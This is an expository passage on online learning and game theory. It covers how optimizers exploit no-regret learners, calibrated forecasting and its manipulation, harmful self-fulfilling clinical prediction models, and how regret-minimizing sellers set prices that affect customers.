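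Multiplying all the learner's payoffs by 100 multiplies its swap regret by 100 but does not change what the optimizer can gain. To measure how manipulable a learner is in a finite run, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore use the distance from the average joint play to the nearest distribution in the no-swap-regret menu. If this distance is at most $D$ and the optimizer's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the optimizer gains at most $\sqrt{mn}\,D$ per round, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions. In Hartline's game, a learner that plays Left against Up in a share $p$ of rounds is about $1.15p$ from the menu, however small $\epsilon$ is.

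### Private information

The cap assumes that the learner has the same payoffs in every round. But a buyer's value for an item may change from round to round, and only the buyer may know it. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value does not restore the cap.

Their example simplifies the one from Braverman and colleagues. The item is worth 1/4 or 1/2 to the buyer with equal probability. The seller sets a price of 0 or 1, and the buyer decides whether to buy before seeing the price. A committed seller can earn at most 1/4 per round. One way to earn that is to charge 1 a quarter of the time, so that both kinds of buyer are willing to buy. The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first half of the run and charging 1 afterwards.

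| Part of the run | Price | Buyer when value is 1/2 | Buyer when value is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | Buys | Buys |
| Next sixth | 1 | Buys | Buys |
| Last third | 1 | Buys | Does not buy |

The seller now earns 1/3 per round. Neither of the buyer's two algorithms has swap regret. The algorithm for a value of 1/2 always buys at an average price of 1/2, so it would have done no better by never buying.

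The regret appears when the rounds are grouped by the buyer's complete plan, which specifies an action for each value. During the last third, the plan is to buy only when the value is 1/2. The price is always 1, so never buying would have saved half a unit in half of those rounds, or 1/12 per round averaged over the whole run. Separate algorithms for each value leave this regret in place because the algorithm for the higher value doesn't take into account when the other one stops buying.

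The buyer could restore the cap by treating every complete plan as a single action and running a no-swap-regret algorithm over all of them, but ten possible bids and ten possible values give ten billion plans. Separate algorithms still provide a looser cap, equal to what the seller could earn by commitment if it knew the buyer's value in each round. In this example, the looser cap is 3/8.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a condition that is exactly strong enough, which they call no profile swap regret. It applies to games in which each player's strategy is a point in a polytope, including games with private information and games with several moves, such as poker. To calculate it, write the average joint play as a mixture of pairs $(x_k,y_k)$ with weights $\lambda_k$, where $x_k$ is a strategy for the learner and $y_k$ one for the optimizer. Add up what the learner could have gained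 by best-responding in each pair, and choose the mixture that makes this total smallest:

$$\min\;\sum_k\lambda_k\Big[\max_x u_L(x,y_k)-u_L(x_k,y_k)\Big].$$

In an ordinary game, profile swap regret per round equals swap regret per round. In the selling example it is 1/12, which is also how much the seller earns above its Stackelberg value. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner in these games prevents every optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value if and only if the learner's profile swap regret per round goes to zero.

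They also design polynomial-time algorithms that achieve this. In a game of dimension $d$, the optimizer's total gain above its Stackelberg value is at most of order $\sqrt{dT}$. These algorithms reduce the distance to the menu directly, so they also avoid the slow rates in games like Hartline's, but the learner must know its payoffs and observe the optimizer's actions. Calculating profile swap regret from an arbitrary record of play is NP-hard, even in games with private information. A designer can prove that an algorithm meets the condition, but an inspector who has only the record may therefore have no practical way to calculate the algorithm's profile swap regret.

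### Bidders that resist manipulation

A learner that only has to bid in auctions can use a simpler algorithm. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) studies a buyer who uses gradient ascent. The paper describes a bidding strategy by how often it makes each possible bid, with higher bids used when the buyer values the item more. The buyer's expected payoff is a concave function of these frequencies. After each auction, the algorithm takes a small step in the direction that would have raised the payoff, then moves to the nearest valid set of frequencies.

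Let $M$ be the most a seller can earn per auction with a fixed price. Kumar and colleagues prove that over $T$ auctions, no seller can earn more than $MT$ plus an amount of order $\sqrt T$ from this buyer. The buyer's regret is also of order $\sqrt T$, while the earlier manipulation-resistant algorithm of Braverman and colleagues has regret of order $T^{7/8}$ when values are continuous. For a million auctions, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{7/8}$ is about 178,000, though the actual regrets also depend on constant factors.

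A close relative of gradient ascent is mean-based, and a seller can exploit it. This variant adds up all its past steps and looks for the nearest valid strategy only when it has to bid. Gradient ascent itself discards the part of each step that would take it outside the valid range, so old rounds cannot build up the kind of lead that an optimizer uses.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, identify the condition that makes this work. Suppose that in some round the buyer wins whenever its value is at least $v$, which happens with probability $q$. The buyer's expected payment can be written as

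$$\text{payment}=qv+g,$$

where $g$ is the rate at which the buyer's payoff would begin to rise if it made all its positive bids less often, in equal proportion. The first term is what the seller would have earned by posting a price of $v$, so it is at most $M$. Over the whole run, the seller therefore earns at most $MT$ plus the sum of the $g$ terms. This sum is the buyer's "linearized regret" against always bidding 0, and a suitable algorithm keeps it small.

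For example, suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that $M=0.25$. The buyer bids 0.40, just enough to win, whenever its value is at least 0.30. It wins 70% of the time and pays 0.28 on average, of which $qv$ is 0.21 and $g$ is 0.07. The buyer earns 0.175 per round and would have earned nothing by bidding 0, so ordinary regret against bidding 0 doesn't reveal a problem. The problem shows up in the slope, because the buyer is paying 0.40 for items worth only 0.30 to it at the margin.

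Cai, Luo and colleagues also construct a case in which the seller earns more than $M$ in the long run even though the buyer's ordinary regret is negative. However, any no-regret algorithm for linear payoffs can control linearized regret. A seller can exploit exponential weights if the buyer runs a separate copy for each value, but not if the buyer runs one copy over bid frequencies and updates it with these slopes. With $K$ positive bids, the seller's total excess is then at most of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$, and another algorithm reduces it to a constant. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) extends the approach to sellers who change the auction format over time, provided that bidding more never reduces a buyer's chance of winning and nobody has to take part.

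None of these proofs requires the bidder to have no swap regret. This is consistent with the converse, under which an algorithm with high swap regret is guaranteed to fail in some game, but not necessarily in an auction. Someone choosing an algorithm for a single known market may therefore get the same protection from a weaker condition that is easier to meet.

### Several learners at once

Kumar and colleagues prove that one version of their algorithm also works when every buyer in an auction uses it. Collina and colleagues show how joint protection can fail in other games, using an example in which an owner and two sellers each choose 0 or 1 in every round. A seller earns 1 if it matches the owner, and the owner earns 1 if the two sellers differ.

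Both sellers run the no-swap-regret algorithm of Blum and Mansour. They see the same history, so they always play 1 with the same probability $p$, but they draw their actions independently. Their actions differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p=1/2$. The owner can keep $p$ very close to 1/2 by alternating between 0 and 1, which earns it almost 0.5 per round.

Tossing a fair coin each round earns the owner about 0.485 per round, which is less than alternation earns. One of the two actions gets ahead by chance, so both sellers lean towards it and agree more often. Collina and colleagues prove that every fixed mix earns less than alternation, and that the gap does not vanish in longer runs.

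The paper calls the sellers manipulable because the owner does better by varying its play than by repeating any fixed mix. This is a different test from whether the owner exceeds the Stackelberg value. If the owner chooses by flipping a fair coin, the sellers are indifferent between their actions. If they break ties in the owner's favor, one always plays 0 and the other always plays 1. The Stackelberg value under that tie-breaking rule is 1, and the owner does not reach it by alternating.

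The proof of the cap fails here because it needs a single grouping of the rounds. Each seller's swap regret is defined on rounds grouped by that seller's own action, and the two groupings differ. Neither seller's no-swap-regret condition ensures that the sellers respond together as they would to some fixed mix of the owner's actions.

The remedy steers play towards outcomes in which the sellers are in Nash equilibrium with one another, given some mixed strategy by the owner. Each round, the sellers solve a game in which an imaginary owner replaces the real one, and the game's equilibrium is the target for that round. The imaginary owner's payoffs come from a running sum of the differences between actual play and the targets in past rounds. Because the imaginary owner is best-responding, no action by the real owner can add an error in the direction of the accumulated one. The squared length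 of the sum therefore grows by at most 2 per round, so the average error after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2/T}$.

This requires the sellers to know one another's payoffs and to settle on the same equilibrium each time. If one of them stops cooperating, the others can notice that their earnings no longer fit the prediction and switch to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm.

Collina and colleagues show that learners can't avoid the slow computation of Nash equilibria. They take any two-player game, make both players learners, and add an optimizer whose actions do not affect the learners' payoffs. In each round, the optimizer sees the learners' current mixed actions, names one learner and an alternative action, and receives whatever that learner would have gained by switching to it. The optimizer earns nothing if the learners are in equilibrium, but if they are not close to one, some learner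 has a profitable switch and the optimizer collects the gain. Learners who hold the optimizer's average payoff near zero must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium in many rounds. If their algorithms were fast, running them would quickly find Nash equilibria in every two-player game.

The remedy does not necessarily reduce what the owner earns. Collina and colleagues add a step that lets the owner obtain any equilibrium response from the sellers by repeating a fixed mix of actions, so it has no reason to vary its play. In one such response in the matching game, the sellers always choose different actions, and the owner can now earn 1 per round instead of 0.5. Each seller still matches the owner half the time and loses nothing. Collina and colleagues value the remedy because it makes the owner's behaviour simple and predictable, but it would leave a third party who loses whenever the sellers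 differ worse off.

### When the cap helps a third party

The cap on the optimizer's payoff guarantees the third party a minimum payoff if the third party loses at most what the optimizer gains. Suppose $u_C(x,y)\ge c-u_O(x,y)$ for every pair of actions. If the learner has no swap regret, the third party then averages at least $c-V$ in the long run. This guarantee covers a customer who pays only the optimizer, but not one who also pays the learner, because the cap does not limit what the learner earns.

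If the third party benefits from the same outcomes as the optimizer, the cap hurts it. The game with Left, Mid and Right shows both effects. The third party that lost 4,500 to the manipulation would lose nothing on average if the learner had no swap regret. If its payoffs had the opposite signs, it would gain 10 from Right and Down and lose 10 from Right and Up. The manipulation would then earn it 4.5 per round, but with a no-swap-regret learner it could never average more than zero.

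With the cap in place, the optimizer picks the outcome it most prefers among those in which the learner best-responds. In the Up/Down game, the third party loses 10 a round under that outcome. In the pricing game where two sellers charge 2 or 4, both charge 4. In both games, the optimizer earns exactly its Stackelberg value and the learner has no swap regret.

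## Calibrated forecasts and the people they affect

A learner can avoid swap regret by making calibrated forecasts of what the other player will do and playing a best response to them. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. People also judge weather forecasts, prediction markets and medical models by this standard, and these affect many people who never see a forecast.

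### Ten days of rain

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) compares three sets of rain forecasts over ten days. The table names the three forecasters Ana, Ben and Cara, and adds a fourth, Dan, who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry | Rain | Rain | Rain | Rain |
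| Ana | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Cara | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dan | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

It rained on four of the five days when Ana said 80% and on one of the five when she said 20%, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben and Dan are too. Cara is not, because it stayed dry on one of her 100% days and rained on one of her 0% days. If a forecaster says $p$ on $n_p$ of $T$ days, and it rains on a fraction $r_p$ of those days, the calibration error is

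$$K=\sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}\,|r_p-p|.$$

Cara's error is 0.2 and the others' is zero. A forecaster is calibrated if $K$ goes to zero over a long run. Real forecasters can miss by much more than Cara. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time.

Calibration is only one part of accuracy. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, so lower is better. Foster and Hart (2023) explain that the score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, which is low when the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Ana scores 0.16, Cara 0.20, Ben 0.24 and Dan 0.25. Cara fails the calibration test but scores better than Ben and Dan, who pass it.

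### From calibration to no swap regret

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if all players best-respond to calibrated forecasts of one another's actions, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The main step is to show that such a player has no swap regret. In the rounds where the player chose some action $x$, its forecasts may have varied, but $x$ was a best response to each. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so $x$ is also a best response to the average of those forecasts. Calibration means that this average matches what the opponent did in those rounds, so no substitute for $x$ would have earned more.

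The argument also works with small errors. If the player's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the forecasts concern a yes-or-no event, swap regret per round is at most $2K$.

The proof requires the player to respond to the same forecast in the same way every time. Foster and Vohra show why with a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, which leaves them indifferent between heads and tails. Both then play heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins always match, so the second player loses every round and would win every round by swapping heads and tails.

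They also prove a converse result that in almost every game, players with suitable calibrated forecasts can end up at any correlated equilibrium, including the one that is worst for a third party.

A decision-maker who relies on someone else's forecasts gets the same protection. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor market earns 2 by opening on a dry day, loses 3 by opening on a wet day, and earns nothing by staying closed. Opening is worthwhile if the chance of rain is at most 40%. Jain and Perchet prove that if the forecasts are calibrated, a decision-maker who takes them at face value has no regret about its response to any of them. Over the ten days, the organiser earns 5 by following Ana and nothing by following Ben or Dan, with no regret in any of the three cases. Following Cara would also earn 5, because her forecasts lead to the same decisions as Ana's. Calibrated forecasts are therefore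 safe to act on even when they are uninformative.

### Passing without knowledge

To be calibrated, Dan needs to know only that half of all days are wet. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that, whatever the weather does, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. As with regret, the randomness is necessary. Without it, an opponent who controlled the weather could predict each forecast and make it wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

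The proof in Foster and Vohra's survey treats forecasting as a zero-sum game against an opponent who decides whether it rains. If the opponent had to reveal its plan first, including the probabilities behind any random choices but not their results, the forecaster could calculate the true chance of rain each day. Announcing that chance to the nearest percentage point would keep the calibration error small over a long run. The minimax theorem implies that some randomised forecasting method does equally well without seeing the plan.

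This result helps a learner but is a drawback for anyone who wants to use calibration to tell experts from impostors. One response is to add more checks. If the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, on even days and on odd days. But it fails a check of the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then.

But an ignorant forecaster can learn to pass any list of checks that a computer could run. The survey also describes Alvaro Sandroni's theorem about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If anyone who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, then someone who knows nothing can also pass it with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

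*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that tests without this weakness exist but must use predictions that depend on data nobody has observed yet. The expert would have to say today what it would forecast next month after each possible run of weather. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test. "Manipulable" here describes a test that an ignorant expert can pass, not a learner that an optimizer can exploit.

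A decision-maker may care less about detecting false theories than about not being harmed by them. Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, design a test that a false theory can pass only if adopting it would not leave her substantially worse off than relying on her own initial theory. The guarantee covers only her payoff. If the theory leads her to open the market more often in the rain without reducing her profit, the guarantee does not protect the people who work there.

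### An expert who reveals less than it knows

An expert who knows the probabilities can pass a calibration test by reporting them, but may profit from being vaguer. In Jain and Perchet's rain example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. The true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and over time half of all days are wet. Suppose the market's suppliers pay the expert a commission of 1 every time the market opens. The stall workers, who are third parties, get soaked whenever it opens in the rain.

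If the expert is truthful, the organiser opens only after dry days. The expert can do better by saying 40% after every dry day and tossing a coin after each wet day to choose between 40% and 80%. It then says 40% on three quarters of all days. Two thirds of those days follow a dry day and one third follow a wet day, so the share of them with rain is $\tfrac23\times0.2+\tfrac13\times0.8=0.4$. The forecasts are calibrated, and the organiser is just willing to open at 40%. If the organiser needed a stronger reason to open, the expert could include slightly fewer of the days that follow a wet day and say 39% instead.

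| Forecasts | Market opens | Organiser earns per day | Expert earns per day | Workers get soaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 20% or 80% | 50% of days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% of days |
| Coarse: 40% or 80% | 75% of days | 0 | 0.75 | 30% of days |
| Always 50% | Never | 0 | 0 | Never |

With the coarse forecasts, the organiser loses its whole profit and the workers get soaked three times as often, but the organiser has no regret. Other third parties may gain, such as a musician paid for each market day, who would prefer the coarse forecasts to the truthful ones.

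Jain and Perchet determine exactly how much freedom calibration leaves the expert in choosing forecasts. The expert can blend different true probabilities into one forecast, but it can't make forecasts more extreme than the truth. In the rain example, it could not keep saying 0% or 100%. They prove that the expert's best long-run payoff equals what it could earn by publicly committing in advance to a rule for turning its knowledge into forecasts. The proof assumes that the pattern of the weather is stable over time and that the penalty for failing the test is large enough to deter the expert from cheating.

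Their main application is a financial platform whose users spend more time on it when its forecasts are less certain. The market has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one day to the next, so truthful forecasts would be 5% and 95%. With one choice of parameters, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85%, which it achieves by giving the opposite signal one time in nine.

Replacing the calibration test with a learning algorithm may make things worse. Jain and Perchet consider a mean-based decision-maker who keeps separate totals for each forecast. In their example, the expert says "low" when the chance of rain is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, then swaps the two words halfway through the run. Because the totals still include the rounds before the swap, the decision-maker keeps choosing actions that suit the old meanings, or a compromise between old and new. The expert averages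 about 2.55 per round, compared with at most 2 under a calibration test. The decision-maker's average falls from 6.4 under truthful forecasts to 5, again with no regret. The expert would have failed a calibration test, because by the end of the run it has rained on half of the days with a "low" forecast.

### Leading a calibrated learner

An optimizer can influence forecasts of its own actions. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a learner that forecasts the optimizer's mixed action each round and best-responds to the forecast. Such a learner has no swap regret, so the optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. The paper also proves that the optimizer can reach this value without knowing the learner's payoffs in advance.

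The optimizer first learns how the learner responds to different mixed actions. It repeats one mixed action until the learner's forecasts reflect it, observes which action the learner settles on, and tries another. It then commits to a nearly optimal mixed action, chosen far enough from the boundary where the learner would switch responses that small forecast errors will not cause a switch. The method works if the response most useful to the optimizer is optimal for the learner across a reasonably large range of mixed actions.

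Full calibration would be slow to achieve in a game where the optimizer has many actions, because the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of actions. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the learner can rule out swap regret with a much weaker condition. It groups its forecasts by the response they lead to, and makes sure that the average forecast in each group matches the optimizer's average play over the same rounds. There are only as many groups as the learner has actions.

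They also design forecasts that are calibrated over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run. These adapt quickly when the optimizer changes its behaviour, which helps the learner but also lets the optimizer finish its experiments sooner. An optimizer's ignorance of the learner's payoffs therefore protects a third party only temporarily, and faster-adapting forecasts shorten that protection. In the Up/Down game, the optimizer plays Down without needing to experiment, and the sooner the learner's forecasts converge on Down, the sooner the third party starts losing 10 a round.

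### Forecasts that change the outcome

Many forecasts affect what they predict, which is called *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a credit-risk model that leads customers to change their finances to get a better score. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

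The harm can occur without a strategic optimizer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and it treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects but respond better to radiotherapy.

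Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, all of whom used to receive radiotherapy, and the hospital now treats only those with a forecast above 45%.

| Tumour | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Model's forecast | Survival before the model | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the model looks better on a common measure of discrimination, the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

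Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC can't fall after deployment under the following conditions:

- The hospital previously treated everyone or no one.
- It now treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and this includes some patients but not all.
- The mix of patients stays the same.
- Survival is the predicted outcome, and treatment never reduces it.

The policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited from it. In simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and this did not require extreme assumptions about how well the treatment worked.

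The problem here shows up in the model's calibration but not in its AUC. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to outcomes. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore neither harmed nor helped anyone.

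The danger comes when the hospital updates the model, which van Amsterdam and colleagues note is what many experts recommend when a model's performance changes. If the hospital refits this one to recent data, the forecast for fast-growing tumours becomes 20%. The model is calibrated again, but the patients still go untreated, and the 20 additional deaths in each such group now match the forecast. The theorem does not rule this out, because the updated model was never calibrated on data from the time when everyone received treatment.

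With a threshold of 45%, 20% is the only calibrated forecast for these patients. A forecast high enough to get them treated would be too high, because only 40% survive with treatment. If the threshold were 30%, forecasts of 20% and 40% would both be calibrated, so a calibration test could not distinguish the harmful forecast from the harmless one.

A model can also look inaccurate because it helped people. Suppose a model correctly identifies patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them a drug that halves the risk. The model now appears to overestimate their risk by a factor of two. If an equally large group has a 10% risk and remains untreated, the model's AUC across both groups falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A regulator who required forecasts to stay accurate after deployment might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

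The usual link between calibration and regret fails in these cases because it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. An organiser can calculate from the weather record what a market would have earned on a day it was closed, but a hospital can't tell from the deaths of untreated patients how many would have survived with treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example, in which a hospital withholds a form of life support from stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts that few of them will survive. If the technology later improves enough to help them, the hospital may never find out.

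Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would show a benefit of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, so the hospital would treat patients with fast-growing tumours instead. To test whether a model helps patients, they favour a trial that gives it to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

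### Calibration by group and for every user

One proposed improvement requires calibration separately within each group on a list. This prevents errors in different groups from cancelling out, and can also limit how vague an expert can be. In the market example, the organiser could check the forecasts separately for days that follow rain. The coarse forecasts would fail, because when the expert says 40% on those days, it rains 80% of the time. An expert who had to pass this check after both wet and dry days would have to be truthful, and the workers would again get soaked on 10% of days instead of 30%. The repair works because yesterday's weather is public and is all the expert knows. If the expert also had a private radar, the expert could still give a single blended forecast for days that looked the same to the organiser.

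Requiring calibration within groups does not solve the hospital's problem. Before the hospital used tumour growth, a forecast of 50% for every patient would have been calibrated overall, and with a threshold of 45% everyone would have been treated. Requiring calibration by growth rate would replace this forecast with the more accurate 60% and 40%, which lead the hospital to withdraw treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

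Another approach aims to protect everyone who uses a forecast, even when the forecaster doesn't know their goals. Full calibration does this in the long run, but it can take a great deal of data. Haghtalab and colleagues describe several newer conditions that are easier to meet and still guarantee that every user who best-responds to the forecasts has no regret. Some cover external regret and others cover swap regret.

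Calibration protects third parties who can act on the forecast themselves, but not those whose outcomes depend on someone else's decision. A stall worker who sees the forecast can use it to decide whether to bring a raincoat, and can do as well as any rule based on that forecast allows, although a more informative forecast might have kept the worker drier. A patient with a fast-growing tumour may also know the forecast, but the hospital decides who gets radiotherapy.

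## Two sellers, one learning rule and the customers

Customers are the third party in most research on learning algorithms and prices. The usual model is Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods compete on price alone. Each round, two sellers each pick a price from $1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. A customer willing to pay up to 1 buys one unit from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. Neither seller has costs, so the price the customer pays equals the sellers' combined payoff, and a monopolist would charge 1.

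With $k=100$, prices are in cents and the monopoly price is a dollar. If both sellers charge 50 cents, each earns 25 cents on average, and either could earn 49 by charging a cent less. Because of this incentive to undercut, no Nash equilibrium of a single round has a price above 2 cents. Ordinary competition therefore protects customers almost completely in this game, and any higher price must come from how the sellers behave over many rounds.

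### When both sellers learn

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if neither seller has swap regret, each earns at most about one cent per round in the long run. The argument is the same as for bidders in a first-price auction. Suppose the highest price that either seller keeps charging is 60 cents. A seller that charges 60 then makes a sale only if its rival also charges 60. In those ties it earns 30 cents on average, but would earn 59 by charging 59. If the two never tie, it earns nothing at 60 and would earn something at 1 cent. Either way, it has swap regret. The same argument rules out every highest price above 2 cents, so customers pay at most 2 cents.

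Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices also fall to the competitive level if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms. The sellers first learn to avoid the highest price. Once they rarely charge it, the next price down becomes a bad choice, and so on down the list. The proof's upper bound on the time this takes is of order $k^{3k}\sqrt{T\log k}$ rounds, where $k$ is the number of prices. With only 20 prices, $k^{3k}$ is about $10^{78}$.

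Actual learners can be much faster. Suppose both sellers start at a dollar and then always charge whichever price has the highest total payoff so far. At first they cut the price by a cent every round. The cuts then slow down, because a lower price needs more rounds for its total payoff to exceed that of the current price. The sellers reach 10 cents after about 2,200 rounds and 2 cents after about 100,000. If they reprice every minute, customers wait a day and a half for the 10-cent price and ten weeks for the 2-cent price. If they reprice daily, the waits are six years and 274 years.

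This kind of learning protects customers only as well as competition does. A seller with much lower costs than its rival can charge almost as much as the rival's cost without losing a sale. Maiti and colleagues simulated a seller with no costs against one with a cost of 0.50 per unit. Both used Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm for 10 million rounds, and the most common price was close to 0.50. When the rival's cost was 1, the most common price was only about 0.80. That price rose if the high-cost seller learned faster and fell if the low-cost seller did, so the regret guarantee alone did not determine what customers paid.

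### High prices without external regret

Customers have much less protection if the sellers merely have no external regret. Ligett and Piliouras, in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, describe a 2010 result by Nadav and Piliouras that two regret-minimizing sellers can make significant profits in Bertrand competition.

For example, suppose that prices can take any value up to 1 and that the sellers follow a shared schedule, always charging the same price as each other but varying it from round to round. For every $p$ between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and 1, the price is at least $p$ in a fraction $1/(ep)$ of rounds. In about 37% of rounds, the price is exactly 1. The average price is $2/e$, or about 0.74, and each seller gets half of that, about 0.37.

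A seller that always charged some fixed price $p$ in this range would make a sale in a share $1/(ep)$ of rounds. It would earn

$$p\times\frac{1}{ep}=\frac1e\approx 0.37,$$

which is what it earns already. Neither seller has external regret, and customers pay 74% of the monopoly price. Both sellers have swap regret of about 0.37, because either could undercut the other slightly in every round and take the whole market.

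Feldman and colleagues found the same numbers in first-price auctions. If two bidders both value an item at 1, a bidder who wins with a bid of $b$ keeps $1-b$, as if it had made a sale at that price. In the worst case for the auctioneer, the bidders keep $2/e$ between them, which leaves the auctioneer with the 26% reported earlier.

Maiti and colleagues extend the result to markets where customers buy less as the price rises. Whatever the demand curve, two sellers with equal costs can each earn at least $1/(4e^2)$ of the monopoly profit, or about 3.4%, under no-regret play. In the best outcomes they computed for several standard demand curves, each seller earned close to $1/e$ of the monopoly profit, or about 37%. High prices in these markets also drive some customers away.

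These results concern what a no-regret condition permits. For any such schedule, some pair of no-regret algorithms will follow it together, but two shops that bought their software separately would be unlikely to end up with such a pair. Two mean-based sellers would not keep to the schedule, because their prices fall to the competitive level. Maiti and colleagues therefore warn that the regret guarantee alone is not enough to predict what a particular algorithm will do.

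Maiti and colleagues also prove that requiring only one of the two sellers to have no swap regret is not enough. Suppose seller A has no swap regret and seller B has no external regret. A charges at least $p$ in a fraction $0.18/p$ of rounds, for every $p$ from 0.18 to just under 1. When A charges $x$, B charges slightly more than $x$ with probability $1/e$. Otherwise B charges between $x/e$ and $x$, with probabilities that make every price in that range equally good for A. A therefore never gains by replacing $x$ with another price. B earns 0.18 per round on average, which is also the most it could earn from a fixed price. Customers pay 0.36 on average.

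In a larger market, two sellers without swap regret are enough to keep the price in the zero-cost game at 2 cents or less, whatever the other sellers do. The argument about the highest price still works when applied to those two alone, because either can make a sale only if its price is no higher than the other's.

### One learner and one optimizer

The main result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues concerns a learner whose rival is trying to make money rather than avoid regret. The rival's strategy can be simple. For example, it could ignore the learner and pick a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every round.

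If the learner charges $p$, it sells in a fraction $1-p$ of rounds and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. This is highest at $p=1/2$, so any no-regret learner settles there and earns $1/4$. The rival sells when its own price is below $1/2$. That happens half the time, at an average price of $1/4$, so the rival earns $1/8$. Customers pay the sum, $3/8$, whereas competition would bring the price down almost to zero.

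The learner has no regret of either kind. The rival could have earned almost $1/2$ by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its regret is $3/8$. But if the rival did charge just under $1/2$ every time, the learner would soon undercut it, and both would earn less as the price fell.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay high against any no-regret learner if the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They show that random pricing earns the rival at least $6/625$ per round, a little under one cent when the monopoly price is a dollar. As the list of prices gets finer, the competitive price shrinks but this bound does not. The bound is so low because they round generously at every step of the proof. With continuous prices, the exact figure is the $1/8$ calculated above.

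The learner shares in the profits. If the rival averages $c$ per round, it must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a share $c/2$ of rounds, since otherwise its average would be below $c$. The learner could have charged $c/2$ in every round and averaged at least $c^2/8$, even if it only tied when the rival charged $c/2$ or more. Because the learner has no regret, it earns at least that much per round in the long run.

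A technique from Feldman and colleagues gives much tighter limits. Let $u$ be the learner's average payoff. No fixed price $p$ would have earned it more, so the rival charges more than $p$ in at most a share $u/p$ of rounds. Customers can pay more than $p$ only in those rounds. The average price they pay is therefore at most

$$\int_0^1 \min\!\left(1,\frac{u}{p}\right)dp \;=\; u+u\ln\frac1u.$$

Subtracting the learner's $u$ leaves at most $u\ln(1/u)$ for the rival. This is never more than $1/e$, so no rival can average more than about 0.37 against any no-regret learner. A rival can earn $1/8$, as much as random pricing earns, only if the learner earns at least 0.038. Customers then pay the two sellers at least 0.16 in total.

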